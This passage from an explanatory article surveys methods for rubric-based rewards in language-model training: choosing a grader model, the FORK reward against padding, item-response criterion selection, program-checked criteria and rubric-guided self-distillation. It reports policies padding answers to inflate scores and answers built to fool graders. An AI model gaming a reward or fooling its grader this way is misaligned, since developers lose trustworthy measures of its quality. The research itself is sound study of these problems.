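Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was chosen as the grader because it had the highest average score, 0.714. It is much smaller than the runner-up but scored higher on average because it was far better at spotting factual errors. The runner-up did better on three of the five judgments, including the one that ordinary rubric rewards depend on, so a developer using such a reward could reasonably have picked it instead. How graders rank therefore depends on which judgments the reward requires.

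All five candidates did poorly at judging whether a sentence was necessary, with no correlation above 0.575. This was the weakest judgment for four of them, while Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was slightly worse at judging correctness. All five did best at choosing the better of two answers.

The sample is too small to separate the top two. Each answer has only one threshold, for example, and a correlation near 0.8 from 40 values has a standard error of about 0.06. The reference is also imperfect because one of its three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is itself low-priced.

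A larger check would have been cheap, even though using a frontier model as the training grader is expensive. At Fable's price, and assuming 26 criteria per answer, one-word verdicts on all the criteria would cost about $10 for 40 answers and about $240 for 1,000. The same money could pay for occasional checks on the policy's answers during training, which would be more informative.

### A reward that penalises padding

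Ryu and colleagues needed to judge which of an answer's sentences were necessary because the usual rubric reward measures only recall, the share of the rubric that an answer covers. Their reward, FORK, also measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are correct and necessary.

The weak results for necessity were a reason not to ask the grader about it directly. Instead, the grader identifies which sentences help to meet each criterion, and those sentences share one unit of credit equally. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence counts as necessary if its total credit across all criteria reaches that threshold. If four sentences repeat the same warning, each gets a quarter of a unit, so with a threshold of 0.5 none of them counts unless it also helps to meet another criterion. The rule is harsh because even the first warning loses credit when the policy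 repeats it.

FORK combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a weighted harmonic mean:

$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores only 0.18, while a simple average would be 0.5. Padding an answer to cover a few more criteria therefore seldom raises its score.

On the medical test prompts, the policy trained with FORK ($\beta = 1$) won 68.0% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, while the policy trained with the usual reward won 3.1%. FORK's answers averaged 3,533 characters, compared with 9,195 for the usual reward. Recall fell from 35.7% to 32.5%, but it was 35.8% with $\beta = 1.25$, so shorter answers need not cover less of the rubric. GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, did the final scoring.

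Judging necessity indirectly seems to have helped. When Ryu and colleagues asked the same grader directly whether each sentence was necessary, the resulting policy won only 44.0% of comparisons. In a separate test, they deleted sentences from answers, starting with those judged unnecessary. With the credit method, recall hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone, while with direct questions it fell steadily from the start. Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones made better use of the same small model, but it requires more grading per answer, which is easier to accept when the grader is cheap to run.

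### Grading only the informative criteria

With an ordinary rubric reward, a criterion that gets the same verdict for every answer in a group cancels out when GRPO compares the answers. This was true of between 52% and 81% of criteria across the datasets and policies that Yazdani and colleagues examined. A developer who could identify these criteria in advance could save money by not grading them.

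Yazdani and colleagues predict this with item response theory, which test designers use to choose exam questions. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A small network estimates both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

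where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expected information from the verdict, known as Fisher information, is

$$I_j = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. Information is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. For two criteria with the same discrimination, one that an answer has a 98% chance of meeting gives about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance.

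The grader first judges the criterion that provides the most total information across the group's eight answers. The method then updates its estimate of each answer's quality, picks the next criterion and continues until it has used its budget. Each answer's final estimate replaces the weighted share of criteria met as its reward.

With a budget of half the criteria, the method made 49% fewer grader calls. Median step time fell by 24% on medical data, from 2,336 seconds to 1,787, and by 29% on science data, from 2,363 seconds to 1,686. The table shows how the method affected a 4-billion-parameter policy's average score on three datasets with weighted rubrics and one with equal weights.

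| Reward | Criteria judged | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 70.0 |
| Weighted share of criteria | all | 73.8 |
| Weighted share of criteria | random half | 71.4 |
| Estimated quality | all | 75.2 |
| Estimated quality | random half | 73.2 |
| Estimated quality | most informative half | 73.9 |

Training with half the grader calls produced a policy as good as one trained with the usual reward and every criterion. This was mostly due to the new way of turning verdicts into a reward. With a random half of the criteria, the new reward scored 1.8 points higher than the usual one, and choosing the criteria carefully added only another 0.7. Each condition had a single training run, so the 0.7 could be noise.

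Halving the budget also makes the reward less exact. To keep the GRPO advantages at a 95% correlation with those from full grading, the method could skip only 21% of criteria on average, compared with 10% for random selection.

The method assumes that all criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful for a criterion such as including a safety warning in a technical answer. It may also miss rare faults. If nearly every answer avoids a certain mistake, the criterion against it carries little information, so the grader will seldom check it. A policy that began to make the mistake might then go unpenalized for some time. Occasionally grading the full rubric would guard against this with little extra computation.

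The time savings may be smaller on a dedicated grading machine that works on hundreds of requests at once. The method has to wait for one set of verdicts before it can choose the next criterion, and that wait could slow such a machine down, though it hardly matters when a service handles only eight requests at a time.

### Leaving the comparison to a program

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce how much the grader has to decide rather than how often it is called. They train a model to answer questions about images, and many of their criteria have a definite value, such as a time, a number or a position in the image. For these criteria, a language model only extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, which it could copy by mistake, or the image,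 which it might use to solve the problem itself. The same language model judges the remaining criteria in the usual way.

Programs could check 61% of the 58,224 criteria in the grader's training data. A language model would still have to read every answer to find the values to check, so this would not cut the grading cost by 61%. But the model could be less capable for these criteria, because finding a value in a text is easier than deciding whether it is right.

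Checking by program made little difference on ordinary answers, where the grader's accuracy was 95.0% with the programs and 95.3% without them. It reduced false positives on answers that Yu and colleagues had built to fool the grader, from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never state a final result and from 21.2% to 18.0% for deliberate attacks. These differences may matter more in training than their size suggests.

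The remaining 18.0% still leaves a lot of room for attacks. The program compares values correctly, but an attack can cause the language model to extract a value that the answer never properly gives. On these attacks, false positives were more common for extracted values (21.4%) than for ordinary judgments (13.7%), though the two groups contain different criteria.

In training, the method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. This comparison shows the value of adding rubric criteria to a final-answer check. Measuring how much the programs contribute would require comparing against a policy trained on the same rubrics with a language model judging everything.

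### Training without a grader

A model usually writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use this to remove the grader from training altogether. The policy writes one answer without seeing the rubric. A frozen copy of the starting model, which does see the rubric, then reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards those of the copy:

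$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, \text{rubric}, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The policy gets a signal at every token, whereas GRPO gives it one number for the whole answer.

The GRPO comparison runs used 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data. Even with a whole rubric graded per call, they required about 1.0 million grader calls in medicine and 1.6 million in science. Self-distillation requires no grader calls, and the policy writes one answer per prompt instead of 16. The frozen copy still processes each answer, but only in a single forward pass, without generating text.

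Self-distillation is a good replacement for a weak grader, but not always for a strong one. Averaged over four Qwen models, it improved scores by 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. The grader in those GRPO runs was GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. When Rezaei and colleagues switched to GPT-OSS-120B for a 7-billion-parameter policy, GRPO scored about the same as self-distillation in medicine (36.7 against 36.8) and higher in science (39.2 against 35.9). The untrained model had scored 32.4 in science, so self-distillation produced about half the gain of GRPO with the stronger grader.

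Self-distillation avoids some of the damage that a weak grader causes. In a check of medical answers, GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the grader raised the share of false claims from 30.5% to 45.1%, while self-distillation raised it to 35.1%. A language model extracted and checked the claims, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. The frozen copy gives no score that the policy could inflate by adding more material.

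However, the copy's ability limits what the policy can learn. Reading the rubric raised the models' medical scores by 43 to 46 points, and training transferred only about a fifth of that improvement. In science, the rubric raised scores by 31 to 35 points, and training transferred about a ninth. A developer can measure how much the rubric helps before training by having the model answer a few hundred prompts with and without it. If the rubric hardly improves the answers, the policy can learn little from self-distillation, and paying for a good grader is the better choice.
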